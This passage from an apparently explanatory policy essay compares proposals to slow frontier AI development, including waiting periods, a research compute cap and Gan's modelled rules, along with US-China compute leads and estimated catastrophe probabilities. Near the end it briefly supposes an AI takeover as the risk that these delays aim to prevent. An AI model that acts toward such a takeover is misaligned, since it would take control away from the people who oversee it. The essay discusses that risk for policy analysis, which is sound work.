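|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 1 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 | 6.5–7.3 | 3.5–4.3 | 0.5–1.3 |
| 15% research cap | about 12 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Gan's 69-month common rule | 51 | −16.5 | −19.5 | −22.5 |

The waiting periods are shorter than all three leads, though the longer one would use up most of a 3-month lead, which is roughly the gap between the best public American and Chinese models in December. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year, which fits within the lead only if the lead is more than six months, the bottom of Amodei's range. Under any plausible figures, a delay on the scale of Gan's rule would need China's agreement.

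A company acting alone can delay much less. If it is three months ahead of its American rivals and its delay does not slow them, a 14-day wait leaves it about two months ahead. A 60-to-90-day wait puts it behind, so a wait that long needs a law or pact covering the other American developers.

The share f would also depend on the rule. If a company can sell a new model during the waiting period, Chinese developers can start learning from its answers immediately, and f will be lower than if the company has to keep the model private. f would also fall as followers caught up and had less to copy. Security matters too, because a thief who stole the model could suddenly erase the lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies might even end up further ahead if they used a slowdown to protect their models.

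Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the US lead over China in months understates the American advantage, because the US has about nine times as much AI compute. As AI takes over more research, extra chips work like extra researchers, so the US could slow down and later speed up again. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a similar gap between companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

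A research cap would give up much of this advantage while the cap was in force. If American developers cut research from 66% of their compute to 15% and Chinese developers stayed at 66%, the ratio in research compute would fall from nine to one to about two to one. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the US can't. Under the cap, if American compute were split equally among four companies, each would have about half as much research compute as a single Chinese project. A cap therefore relies more than a short wait does on effective export controls and on the government's readiness to lift it. Amodei also wants stronger chip controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

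### Months or many years

People who want to pace AI disagree about how much time would be enough. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.

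Lifland wants a delay of many years because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the safety research. He and Amodei partly disagree about what counts as safe enough. Cutting the risk from 75% to about 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would not be very small.

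Some of the benefit may be available without any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as they would without the rule, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, given the same limit on what customers lose. The AI Futures Project's summer proposal instead guarantees customers at least 70% of compute.

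A 51% risk would still be far above the 6% in Gan's model of a 69-month common rule, which allows safety research to continue for years longer. Larsen and Dean also expect that the year their cap might gain would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to set up a more durable system, such as one of the proposed treaties with China.
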